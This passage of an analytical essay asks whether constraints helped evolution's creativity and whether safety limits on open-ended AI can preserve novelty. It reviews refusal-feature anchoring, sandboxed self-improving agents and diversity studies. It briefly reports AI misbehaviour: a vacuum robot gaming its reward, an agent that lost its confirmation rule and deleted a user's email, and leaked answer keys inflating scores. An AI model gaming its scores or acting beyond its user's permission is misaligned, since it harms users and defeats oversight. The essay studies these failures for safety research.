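In the first experiment, Sharma gradually removed the external goal in 12 runs of 10,000 generations each. A run counted as active if typically at least 10% of changes to the genome lasted more than 500 generations. Seven of the 12 runs were active, significantly more than with four other methods, one of which kept the limits fixed. With so few runs, the true success rate could be from about 30% to 82%. Removing either the adjustable limits or the store of genomes raised the failure rate from 42% to over 90%.

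The test for open-ended growth was stricter, requiring the organisms' complexity, again estimated with a compression program, to keep rising. No run passed. In the seven active runs, complexity levelled off between 140 and 155.

Sharma then let organisms change their surroundings by releasing a lasting chemical, as a beaver changes a river by building a dam. In ten control runs, organisms incurred the penalty for releasing the chemical, but none appeared. After 50,000 generations, behaviour was equally complex with and without the chemical, and the organisms' complexity showed no growth in either case. A later version, which protects new kinds of organism from immediate competition, produced differences in genome size and number of species, but only in a short trial.

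The first experiment supports a weak form of the compatibility claim, because evolution remained active under the constraints. It is poor evidence for the enabling claim, because Sharma reports no comparison with a world without the metabolic cost, and part of the activity depended on a store that reintroduced old genomes. Changes that last 500 generations may also be neutral. The failed test doesn't rule out novelty, since organisms can become different without becoming more complex, but it provides no evidence that constraints alone produce endless growth in complexity.

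Sharma suspects that fixed physical rules are part of the problem and plans to let the rules evolve too. Adams, Jacopin and colleagues made a related argument earlier, in *An Open-Ended Approach to Understanding Local, Emergent Conservation Laws in Biological Evolution* (2024). In most simulations the programmer imposes the constraints, whereas living things maintain many of their own. A cell's membrane confines the chemicals inside it, and those chemicals repair the membrane. Oxygen in the air limits what can live on Earth, and living things help keep it there. Adams and colleagues suggest that studying such self-maintained constraints could help explain how evolution finds new rules as well as new forms. The idea is plausible, but their discussion paper does not test it.

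### When constraints helped

Constraints improved performance or adaptability when they favoured a structure that the task had. A penalty on connections suited tasks that divided into halves, the proportional penalty suited insects whose parts could vary separately, and a growth-like encoding suited robots with four similar legs. The benefit carried over to new tasks because they had the same structure as the old ones. None of these experiments moved networks evolved on a task that divides into parts to one that doesn't, so they don't show how much harm a well-chosen constraint would do if the problem changed more deeply.

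The strength of the constraint also mattered. A moderate penalty on gene connections let networks produce the whole insect family, but increasing the penalty by less than a factor of two stopped them from learning. Digital organisms formed the most species at intermediate resource levels. Draghi and colleagues found the same pattern for robustness. In each case, the researchers found the best strength by trying many, which evolution has no obvious way to do in advance.

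Constraints also hindered evolution less when there were many ways to succeed. Developmental limits kept simulated teeth from matching an exact shape but didn't stop them from becoming rough, because many different shapes are rough. A population is therefore more likely to cope with a constraint when selection rewards what a part does than when it rewards one particular design.

The timing of a constraint also matters. On robots with several faulty joints, the best results came from the hybrid encoding, which began evolution under a strong bias towards regularity and then removed the bias so that evolution could correct individual connections. The early constraint still mattered, because the hybrid also beat both encodings that never had the bias.

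## Language models trained under constraints

The simulated networks and insects were simple enough for researchers to define every useful form in advance, but nobody can do that for large language models, the systems behind chatbots. In 2026 researchers applied the idea of developmental constraint to training these models. Their method preserved a safety behaviour that the models otherwise partly lost, but they did not measure whether the models stayed creative. Other studies have measured how original or varied language models' output is under constraints, with mixed results.

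### How models lose their refusals

Language models can get better at mathematics without anyone supplying the right answers. *Evolving Language Models without Labels* (Zhou, Liang and colleagues, 2025) introduced EVOL-RL, a training method in which the model answers each problem many times and treats the most common answer as correct. Answers that agree with it earn a reward between 0.5 and 1, and the rest earn between −1 and −0.5. Within each range, an answer earns more if its reasoning differs from the others'. In a second method, Absolute Zero, the model sets its own tasks and learns from trying to solve them.

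Neither method rewards a model for refusing harmful requests. *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (Liu, Fu and Ho, 2026) applied both to three small models that initially refused 96–99% of 520 harmful test requests. After 500 training steps, the models refused about 70–75%, and most of the drop came in the first 200 steps.

### Anchoring a small set of features

To prevent this loss, Liu and colleagues restrict changes to the parts of a model involved in refusing. They call the method circuit-anchored evolution, and it has four steps:

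1. A separate tool called a transcoder splits the activity in each layer of the model into many features, only a few of which are active at a time.
2. The researchers run harmful prompts from three collections through the model and score how much each feature contributes to a refusal. They keep the features that matter in all three collections, which are 1.2 to 1.8% of the total.
3. They record how strongly these features respond to a set of reference prompts before training.
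4. During training, they compare the features' current responses to 64 reference prompts with the recorded ones, and penalise any difference. They place no penalty on the other features.

As a check, the researchers weakened and strengthened the chosen features and found that refusals changed accordingly, whereas random features had no consistent effect.

Training then tries to maximise

L(θ) = E(θ) − λA(θ)

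where θ stands for all the adjustable numbers in the model, E is the score that the original training method would maximise, A is the size of the change in the anchored features, and λ is the weight of the penalty. A is the average, over reference prompts x, of

Σ D(f(x; θ₀) ‖ f(x; θ))

The sum runs over the anchored features. The strength of a feature's response to prompt x is f(x; θ₀) before training and f(x; θ) now. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. A feature's strength is a single number, so one version treats it as the centre of a bell curve with a fixed width σ. D is then the squared change in strength divided by 2σ². If σ is 1, a feature that moves from 3 to 4 adds 0.5 to the penalty, and one that moves from 3 to 5 adds 2.

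The formula sets no hard limit on the features, though Liu and colleagues describe them as held within a small bound. A large enough gain in E can outweigh the penalty, as was also possible with the penalty on connections in Clune and colleagues' networks. Liu and colleagues prove that if A stays below some value ε, the average chance of refusing a harmful request changes by at most C√ε, where C is a constant. The proof assumes that refusals depend mainly on the anchored features, and it does not guarantee that A will stay small.

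The method also assumes that the same features control refusals throughout training. *SafeEvo* (2026) casts some doubt on this. It traced the features behind refusals while models were first learning to refuse, and found that more than one set of features could produce refusals and that these sets changed over time. The features may be more stable in models that already refuse reliably.

### Refusals, accuracy and the weight of the penalty

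With the penalty, all three models still refused more than 95% of harmful requests after 500 steps, and their accuracy on reasoning benchmarks rose about as much as without it. Liu and colleagues also tested a larger model and a much longer training run.

| Test | Refusals without anchor | Refusals with anchor | Accuracy without anchor | Accuracy with anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, 500 steps | 69.85% | 98.47% | 64.72% | 64.58% |
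| Gemma-2-2B, 5,000 steps | 61.24% | 95.81% | 45.82% | 45.37% |

The first figure in the table is the same as the paper's figure for a different model, Qwen3-4B. This may be a coincidence or a copying error.

The paper also gives inconsistent values for the penalty weight λ, 0.1 in one place and 0.8 in another. When the researchers varied the weight for one model, refusals rose with it and reached only about 90% at 0.5. A weight of 0.1 is therefore hard to reconcile with refusals above 95%, at least for that model.

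Too large a weight slightly reduced accuracy and made the model refuse many more harmless requests. At a weight of 0.8, Liu and colleagues report that it refused fewer than 18% of 1,000 harmless requests, which could still be well over a hundred. A model that refused everything would score perfectly on the harmful requests, so part of the apparent safety may be a general tendency to refuse.

The paper compares the anchor with a more common approach, in which a second model scores the safety of each answer and the score becomes part of the reward. The safety reward slowed the loss of refusals but also reduced the gains in accuracy. It takes more computing because the second model has to read every answer. The paper plots this comparison without stating the values. The balance between safety and accuracy also depends on the weight given to the safety reward, so a fair comparison would need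 the best weight for each method.

### What benchmark accuracy leaves out

The main limitation is that Liu and colleagues measured capability only as accuracy on benchmarks. They did not measure whether the anchored models found new kinds of solution or how varied their solutions were. Two models can be equally accurate but differ greatly in the variety of their solutions. Zhou and colleagues found this with EVOL-RL when they trained a model on a set of mathematics problems without answers and then tested it on the same problems.

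| Training | Single answer correct | At least one of 16 answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 89.6% |
| Rewarding the majority answer only | 79.3% | 83.2% |
| EVOL-RL without the reward for different reasoning | 79.3% | 88.7% |
| Full EVOL-RL | 79.8% | 93.8% |

The three trained models have almost the same values in the first column. But the one trained only to agree with the majority solved fewer problems in 16 attempts than it did before training, because it had largely stopped producing the alternatives that were sometimes right. Liu and colleagues used EVOL-RL, so they could have reported the second measure with and without the anchor. Even that comparison would show only the range of problems a model can solve, not whether its solutions were new.

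Their results support the compatibility claim for accuracy, which kept rising under the constraint, but not yet for novelty. They do not support the enabling claim, because the anchored models were slightly less accurate in both of the larger tests.

### The comparison with Hox genes

Liu and colleagues compare the anchored features to Hox genes, which they describe as a fixed core surrounded by genes that adapt freely. They say Hox mutations are almost always lethal, and cite a clinical article on such mutations in humans. But evolution has often changed where Hox genes act and what they do, as in the legs of water striders.

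The difference matters because the anchor holds each feature's response close to its old value. A Hox gene under the same restriction would have to stay active in the same parts of the body, so water striders could not have evolved their legs by changing where one is active. Davidson and Erwin's kernels, the small circuits that hardly change, are a closer match to the anchored features, and many Hox genes lie outside them.

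Kernels also persist for a different reason. Selection removes mutations that break a kernel, whereas a model that stops refusing is not penalized in training unless researchers add a penalty. These differences don't affect whether the method preserves refusals, but they do mean that the long history of Hox genes is not evidence that anchoring leaves a model's creativity intact.

### Molecules with more than one requirement

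In *How Creative Are Large Language Models in Generating Molecules?*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured originality as well as success. They asked seven older models, including GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek-V3, to propose drug-like molecules. Some tests added a second requirement, such as being able to pass from the blood into the brain. Software estimated whether each molecule met the requirements. The researchers also counted the "fully creative" molecules, meaning those that were successful, absent from a reference collection and not duplicates of others in the batch.

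The paper says that success rates were consistently higher with two requirements than with drug-likeness alone. Its detailed results show higher success rates in 15 of 21 comparisons and a higher fully creative share in 12.

| Added requirement | Models with a higher success rate | Models with a higher fully creative share |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to synthesise | 7 of 7 | 3 of 7 |
| Can enter the brain | 4 of 7 | 6 of 7 |
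| Absorbed by the intestine | 4 of 7 | 3 of 7 |

A second requirement can help because chemical properties tend to occur together. When Tao and colleagues asked one small model only for molecules that could enter the brain, 62% of its molecules were drug-like, compared with 50% when they asked it for drug-like molecules.

Success and originality sometimes moved in opposite directions when a constraint was added. When the same model also had to make its drug-like molecules easy to synthesise, its success rate rose from 50% to 63%, but it repeated itself more and its fully creative share fell from 35% to 31%. When the molecules from a larger model, LLaMA3-70B, also had to enter the brain, its success rate fell slightly, from 95% to 93%, but its fully creative share rose from 13% to 26%.

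This apparent support for the enabling claim depends on which requirement we start with. If we start with the requirement that molecules enter the brain and then add drug-likeness, the success rate falls in all seven models and the fully creative share falls in five. For LLaMA3-70B, that share drops from 35% to 26%. The order may matter because the model repeated a few familiar molecules when asked only for drug-like ones, and adding the brain requirement reduced that repetition somewhat.

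Showing the models examples narrowed their output more clearly. For one target in the brain, ten examples raised GPT-3.5's success rate from 15% to 54%, but the share of its outputs that were fully creative rose only from 15% to 19%, because most of the additional successes were duplicates or already known.

### Games designed by rules

In *Generative Ontology* (Cheung, 2026), a language model designed 120 board games, 30 under each of four conditions. The first condition had no formal restrictions. The second required the model to fill in a fixed form, with fields such as the goal and how the game ends. The third added rules about how parts fit together, such as that a deck-building game needs cards. The fourth kept the form and the rules but divided the work among several specialised agents, which could also consult existing games and criticise and revise the design.

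The average number of errors fell from 5.03 with no restrictions to 0.10 with the form and zero with the added rules. Creative quality did not improve until the fourth version, which scored 1.59 standard deviations higher than the third for strategic depth and 1.12 higher for fun.

Cheung concludes that constraints enable creativity when combined with specialised agents. The experiment cannot show this, because it never tested the agents without the constraints, and they might have done just as well. The fourth version also used about 8.5 times as much text per design as the first, which could explain some of the gain. The same model designed and scored the games, and nobody played them.

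The error counts are a limited guide to quality, because a rule that catches broken designs can also count an unfamiliar part as a mistake. Cheung also ran the same checks on 20 published games and found an average of 2.80 errors, compared with 1.27 for the generated designs. The published games scored higher for fun, but they often used special pieces that the checks did not recognise.

### Restrictions that reduce variety

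Several other results from 2026 count against the idea that constraints help. Parikh (2026), in *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models*, asked models for single words, such as the name of a tree. In one version the reply had to be in JSON, a format that programs use to exchange data. JSON allows any word, so this requirement didn't rule out any answers. But when the prompt was to pick a word, the share of replies giving the most common answer, "serendipity", rose from 41% without JSON to 64% with it, and the number of different words fell from 52 to 36.

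Most of this change came from different models giving more similar answers. Each model repeated itself only slightly more than before. The data format XML reduced variety about as much as JSON, while putting the answer in square brackets slightly increased it. Parikh suspects that training models to use software tools has linked formats like JSON to conventional answers. If so, a restriction can narrow a model's output through associations from its training, even when it doesn't rule out any answers.

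Other restrictions on form had similar effects. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), a prompt that banned titles and colons produced less varied ideas than any of the nine other prompts. *Invent a Dataset* (2026) reports that requirements such as length, format or persona reduced the diversity of generated data by up to 22%, and did so in every system tested except the researchers' own product.

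### Different constraints for different attempts

Constraints increased variety when they differed between attempts. In *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026), Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues had GPT-4o invent products for college students. They scored diversity as one minus the average similarity between ideas.

| Source of ideas | Diversity |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no additions | 0.679 |
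| GPT-4o with random Shakespeare sonnets | 0.686 |
| GPT-4o with random design constraints | 0.735 |
| GPT-4o with random personas | 0.757 |
| Students | 0.773 |

One constraint required the product to fold flat enough to fit in an envelope. The sonnets were a control because they also varied the prompt but were unrelated to the task, and they made little difference. Stranger constraints moved the ideas further from the students' ideas, but the ideas still clustered together and their diversity did not steadily increase.

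This supports the claim that constraints enable variety, but not that they improve the quality or novelty of individual ideas. Each constraint led GPT-4o to propose products from a different part of the possible range, so the combined set covered more of that range. A safety constraint such as the anchor stays the same for every attempt, so it would not add variety in this way.

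## Does the argument carry over from evolution to open-ended AI?

In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) asked whether an open-ended search can be constrained so that its products are safe, and left the question open. They trace the difficulty to how little direct control the designer has. Someone who wants an accurate image classifier can reward accuracy, but someone running an open-ended search sets up incentives and an environment and hopes that something valuable emerges, as human intelligence emerged from organisms that only had to survive and reproduce. The products may then pursue goals of their own, just as people use birth control even though evolution selected for reproduction.

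Ecoffet and colleagues compare two imaginary societies that want to invent the same technology. In one, scientists study whatever interests them and share everything. In the other, a central agency controls what scientists study and restricts what they share. The controlled society seems likely to make little progress, while the free one may spread better methods of making biological weapons. Ecoffet and colleagues don't know how to design a system that gets the benefits of freedom with little of the risk.

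Ivaxi Sheth and her co-authors took up the problem in 2025 and published a successor paper, *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2026), at ICML, a machine-learning conference. The later paper proposes rules that a system must never break, which would prevent some kinds of failure while leaving the system free to explore elsewhere. It also proposes a complexity budget, which limits how much each product may differ from the one before, so that human overseers can keep up.

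A limit of this kind slows a system but doesn't necessarily stop it. If each product can be at most 10% longer than the last, a hundred steps still allow a nearly 14,000-fold increase in length. A cap on total length is more severe. There are only about a million different strings of 20 binary digits, so a system confined to them must eventually repeat itself.

Sheth and colleagues also describe a three-way trade-off among safety, speed and novelty, in which improving any two makes the third worse. Their example is OpenClaw, an AI agent that acts on its user's behalf. Within about 60 days of its launch, users had contributed more than 5,400 add-on skills, and a security audit of the collection found 512 vulnerabilities. The collection grew faster than it was checked for safety, but we can't tell whether a safer OpenClaw would have produced less novelty. The trade-off should also apply only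 to systems that are already well designed, since a poorly designed one could improve on all three.

Others worry that heavy limits would stifle innovation. Sheth and colleagues discuss the view that safety mechanisms may either fail or restrict a system so much that they destroy its benefits. They reply that they want developers to analyse the risks before deployment, rather than broad limits on development. *What If AI Never Stops Learning?*, a news item from the ELLIS Institute Tübingen, with which one of the paper's authors is affiliated, also concedes that overly tight constraints may limit the creativity that makes such AI valuable.

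### The argument in five premises

An argument from evolution in favour of such limits would need five premises:

1. Evolution worked under constraints.
2. It was creative all the same.
3. The constraints helped it to be creative.
4. Engineers can build whatever made them help into AI.
5. Limits that preserve creativity can also make a system safe.

Nobody disputes that evolution worked under constraints. The other four premises all face objections.

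### The one history we can see

Evolution on Earth was clearly creative, but Earth may not be typical. Suppose life began on a thousand planets under the same physical laws and never got beyond single cells on 999 of them. Anyone able to study evolution would live on the remaining planet. They would see that evolution there was both constrained and creative, but would be wrong to conclude that evolution under those constraints is usually creative.

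Ecoffet and colleagues note that biology provides only one example of open-endedness. They cite Stephen Jay Gould's thought experiment of replaying the tape of life, which he thought would probably not produce human-level intelligence again. They find no simple answer in the evidence from Australia's long isolation, traits that evolved more than once, or laboratory evolution.

One reply is that this single history contains many smaller trials, with successes such as the three origins of vertebrate wings and failures such as the eleven bacterial populations that never evolved the ability to use citrate. These trials show that novelty can arise repeatedly under constraint. But the organisms share distant ancestors already shaped by billions of years of evolution, so the trials are better evidence about modest novelties than about the rise of complex life or intelligence. Researchers can restart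 computer simulations from scratch as often as they like, but so far only in very simple worlds.

### Did the constraints help?

For most biological constraints, nobody has compared evolution with and without the constraint, and the existing comparisons disagree. Penalizing connections helped simulated networks. But fossil groups tend to be most varied early on, which suggests the opposite, and duplicating a gene in bacteria produced more variety without speeding up improvement.

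Pezzulo and Levin (2026), in *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, suggest why some constraints might help. Living things don't have the time or energy to track every detail of their surroundings, so they have to simplify, and Pezzulo and Levin argue that this drives them to generalise. The use of physical constraints is one of five principles of biology that the paper suggests AI designers could borrow.

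Their paper is theoretical, but the simulated insects in a study by Kouvaris and colleagues behaved much as it would predict, as long as the penalty on gene connections was moderate. So the premise holds for some constraints at some strengths, and a designer can't assume it will hold for a new limit.

### Limits that nobody chose

Engineers choose safety limits for AI, but nobody chose the constraints on evolution, many of which evolved along with the organisms. For example, mutations can change how strongly one molar inhibits the next, and past selection may have shaped how fly wings vary. A constraint with that history may suit its organism better than a newly written rule suits an AI system. Pezzulo and Levin similarly contrast organisms, which evolved under pressure to sustain themselves on limited resources, with AI systems, whose structure and training data are chosen by people.

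The laws of physics are an important exception. They never adapted to any organism, yet new forms kept appearing under them, so a system can stay creative under a limit that doesn't evolve with it. Engineers can also run a system with and without a limit and try several strengths before choosing one, which evolution could not do.

Designers of open-ended AI still have to know which feature of evolution to copy. Pezzulo and Levin describe an experiment in which researchers gave tadpoles eyes on their tails. The nerves from these eyes reached the spinal cord, not the brain, yet the tadpoles could learn from what they saw. No mutation or selection had prepared them for this arrangement. If animals owe their capacity for new forms mainly to such flexibility, adding limits to an inflexible AI system would copy the wrong feature. The complexity of the digital organisms in Sharma's Genesis levelled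 off even in the runs that stayed active, which is another reason for caution.

### Shaping variants and forbidding outcomes

A developmental constraint affects which variants arise, as with the colours of butterfly eyespots. Many safety rules act later, when a filter rejects something a system has already made, much as selection removes mammal embryos with the wrong number of neck vertebrae.

The difference matters for safety because a dangerous design exists before the filter rejects it. Ecoffet and colleagues call the problem of finding good designs without ever testing a catastrophic one "selective discovery". In one benchmark they suggest, a search must find as many new behaviours as possible without ever trying one that crashes into a wall.

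A filter also has to recognise harm in things nobody has seen before. Sheth and colleagues count a product A as acceptably safe at time t if

E[h(A) | M] ≤ ε

where h(A) is the harm it does, M is what observers know at that time, and ε is the most expected harm they will accept. Suppose observers think a product has a 1% chance of doing 100 units of harm. Its expected harm is 1, so it passes if ε is 2. If the true chance is 5%, the expected harm is 5 and they should have rejected it. An open-ended system by definition keeps producing things that are harder to predict from what observers knew earlier, so mistakes of this kind should become more likely unless observers keep learning.

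Some safety limits do act on what a system produces in the first place. For example, Liu and colleagues anchored a language model's refusal features, and Sheth and colleagues suggest keeping exploration close to behaviours already known to be safe. How much this restricts exploration depends on whether the safe region can grow. Suppose a system may move up to one unit away from any behaviour that has passed a safety check. If only the original behaviour counts, the system can never go farther than one unit. If every newly checked behaviour counts too, ten checks could take it ten units away. It still couldn't cross a band of unsafe behaviours more than one unit wide, whatever lay on the far side.

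The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes sandboxing as limiting how AI agents can directly influence the world, for example by restricting their ability to post to the internet or edit a computer's files. Inside the sandbox, the agent can still come up with any design. A sandbox therefore resembles the physical limits on evolution more closely than a list of forbidden products does, though it offers less protection once people take a product out and use it.

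### Creative products that do harm

The constraints on evolution did not make its products harmless. Viruses obey the same physical laws as the animals they kill. Ecoffet and colleagues mention the cane toads released in Australia, which caused ecological havoc without solving the problem they were meant to solve, and the "killer bees" that came from an attempt to produce more honey. Pezzulo and Levin add that richer forms of organisation bring new ways to fail. In their view, cancer cells keep pursuing local goals once the body can no longer coordinate them.

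On the other hand, Ecoffet and colleagues point out that breeders bred tame foxes in only 30 generations. This is an encouraging sign that what evolution has produced can be reshaped afterward. But the breeders did it by choosing which foxes would reproduce, so the example doesn't show that any constraint on evolution had made its products safer.

The creative solutions that arise under constraints can themselves be a problem. Male swordtail fish, unable to grow larger, evolved tails that only make them look larger. In an AI system, that would count as gaming the test. Ecoffet and colleagues give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner, rewarded for collecting dirt, that punctures its own bag so it can collect the same dirt repeatedly.

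Many biological constraints also left room for novelty partly because lineages could escape them. Voles changed the timing of tooth growth, and salamanders lost their lungs. A safety limit that an AI system can escape is not much use. Sheth and colleagues describe an OpenClaw agent whose user had told it to ask for confirmation before acting. That instruction was stored in the agent's working memory, which kept changing. When the memory filled up, the software condensed it and dropped the instruction, and the agent began deleting the user's email. Physical laws are the better precedent for safety limits, since no lineage has escaped them and new forms appeared anyway.

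Limits that preserve creativity might still make an AI system safe, but evolution provides almost no evidence that they do. That evidence has to come from experiments that measure both the safety and the creativity of AI systems. Liu and colleagues measured only refusals and accuracy.

### What a limit might exclude

A limit based on present knowledge may rule out the most valuable discoveries. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (Cao and Yang, 2026) argues that the deepest innovations change the space a system searches, as negative numbers did when they gave meaning to calculations that mathematicians previously had to reject. A fixed test of value can miss such an idea because some of the problems the idea helps solve can't be stated until someone has invented it.

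Cao and Yang measure a new concept's value partly by whether it shortens solutions, in total, by more than the length of its definition. Suppose a concept takes 50 symbols to define and shortens each solution from 30 symbols to 20. On three known problems, it raises the total from 90 symbols to 110, but on ten problems it lowers the total from 300 to 250. A system that tests ideas only on the three known problems will discard the concept. To avoid this, Cao and Yang suggest maintaining populations of explorers that can keep apparently useless ideas until a use turns up.

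The argument applies most strongly to fixed tests of value and much less to a sandbox. A limit can also delay a discovery without discarding it. *Infinity Machine* (2026) describes a self-improving research agent that holds any change to itself for review if the gain is suspiciously large. This would delay a genuine breakthrough along with the cheats, but the breakthrough would not be lost if the reviewers could tell them apart.

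Some losses may be worth accepting. A ban on designing dangerous viruses might prevent the development of a few useful vaccines and still be wise. Sheth and colleagues would allow freer exploration in art and games than in drug discovery, where failures could be severe, but we can't use evolution to decide where to draw that line.

### Why safety needs only the compatibility claim

Most of these objections target the idea that constraints make a system more creative, but a case for safety limits doesn't need that idea. Suppose an unrestricted system would make 100 useful discoveries a year, and a limit that prevents most serious accidents reduces the number to 80. The enabling claim is false of this limit because it reduces novelty, but the compatibility claim is still true, and many people would think the limit worth having.

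The compatibility claim is also much better supported, since new forms have arisen under every physical law and many inherited body plans. But it is a weak claim, because it would still be true if a limit allowed only one discovery a year. Anyone proposing a limit therefore has to measure how much novelty it prevents.

If the enabling claim were true of safety limits, developers would adopt the limits out of self-interest, because restricted systems would outperform unrestricted ones. If only the compatibility claim is true, a limit may reduce a system's performance, and a developer who refuses to adopt it may get ahead.

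### A self-improving system inside its limits

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a current system in enough detail to apply this test. Jeff Clune, who worked on the 2020 paper with Ecoffet, helped develop it. The system starts with a simple program built around a language model. One part of the program does tasks, such as predicting whether a conference accepted a research paper. Another part rewrites the program, including itself. The system archives the versions that run and picks some of them to modify further.

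The researchers ran the programs in sandboxes with no general internet access and with caps on time, memory and computing power. They monitored the experiments and logged everything. The programs could not change the language model, the tasks or the scoring. In the main experiments, the rule for picking versions from the archive was also fixed, as it was in the system's predecessor, the *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025). Zhang and colleagues fixed these parts for safety, to prevent programs from gaming their scores, and to keep runs comparable. The barriers were not perfect, since *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026) reports that the code of both systems accidentally leaked the answer key, which may have inflated some scores.

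The table gives median scores over five runs on test tasks that the programs were not supposed to see. In the robot task, a program writes the reward used to train a simulated four-legged robot.

| Version | Predicting paper decisions | Designing robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting program | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Predecessor, with a fixed procedure for choosing improvements | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Predecessor, with that procedure adapted to the tasks by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
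| Hyperagents, with the rewriting part held fixed | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Full Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |

The starting program scored zero on judging papers because it gave its answers in the wrong format, so some of that improvement came from learning the format. But later programs also began to keep notes on what earlier versions had tried and to track which changes had helped. One program was accepting 99% of papers and getting 49% of decisions right. It added a check for lopsided answers, and a later version got 63% right.

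Some of these additions were also useful on a new task. Zhang and colleagues took programs from the paper and robot tasks and had them grade solutions to difficult mathematics problems. Programs with the evolved rewriting part improved by 0.62 within 50 rounds, while those with the original part did not improve.

These results support the compatibility claim, because parts that were useful and new to the program appeared inside the sandbox. But open-endedness requires parts that are new to the people watching, and these were not, since engineers have long used notes and performance records. Nobody ran the system without the sandbox, which would have been hard to justify, so it is unknown how much the sandbox limited the system.

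Zhang and colleagues loosened one of the predecessor's limits, its fixed procedure for choosing improvements, and the new system did much better outside coding. That counts against the enabling claim for this limit. The two systems made similar gains on coding, the task the procedure was designed for, and the full system's lead over the hand-adapted predecessor was not statistically significant. A fixed procedure that suits the task may therefore do little to hold a system back.

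A separate experiment let programs rewrite the rule for picking versions from the archive. The average score on the two tasks was 0.428 with random picking, 0.491 when programs could improve on random picking, and 0.532 with a fixed rule that the researchers designed. With five runs of each, none of the differences was statistically significant. There is no sign that fixing the rule held the system back, though the experiment was too small to show that it helped.

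The system's progress levelled off within a few hundred rounds. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the fixed tasks and scoring are responsible, and they suggest letting both evolve. But fixed scoring is also one of the system's protections against cheating. If they are right, the developers kept the limit most likely to be holding the system back partly for safety.
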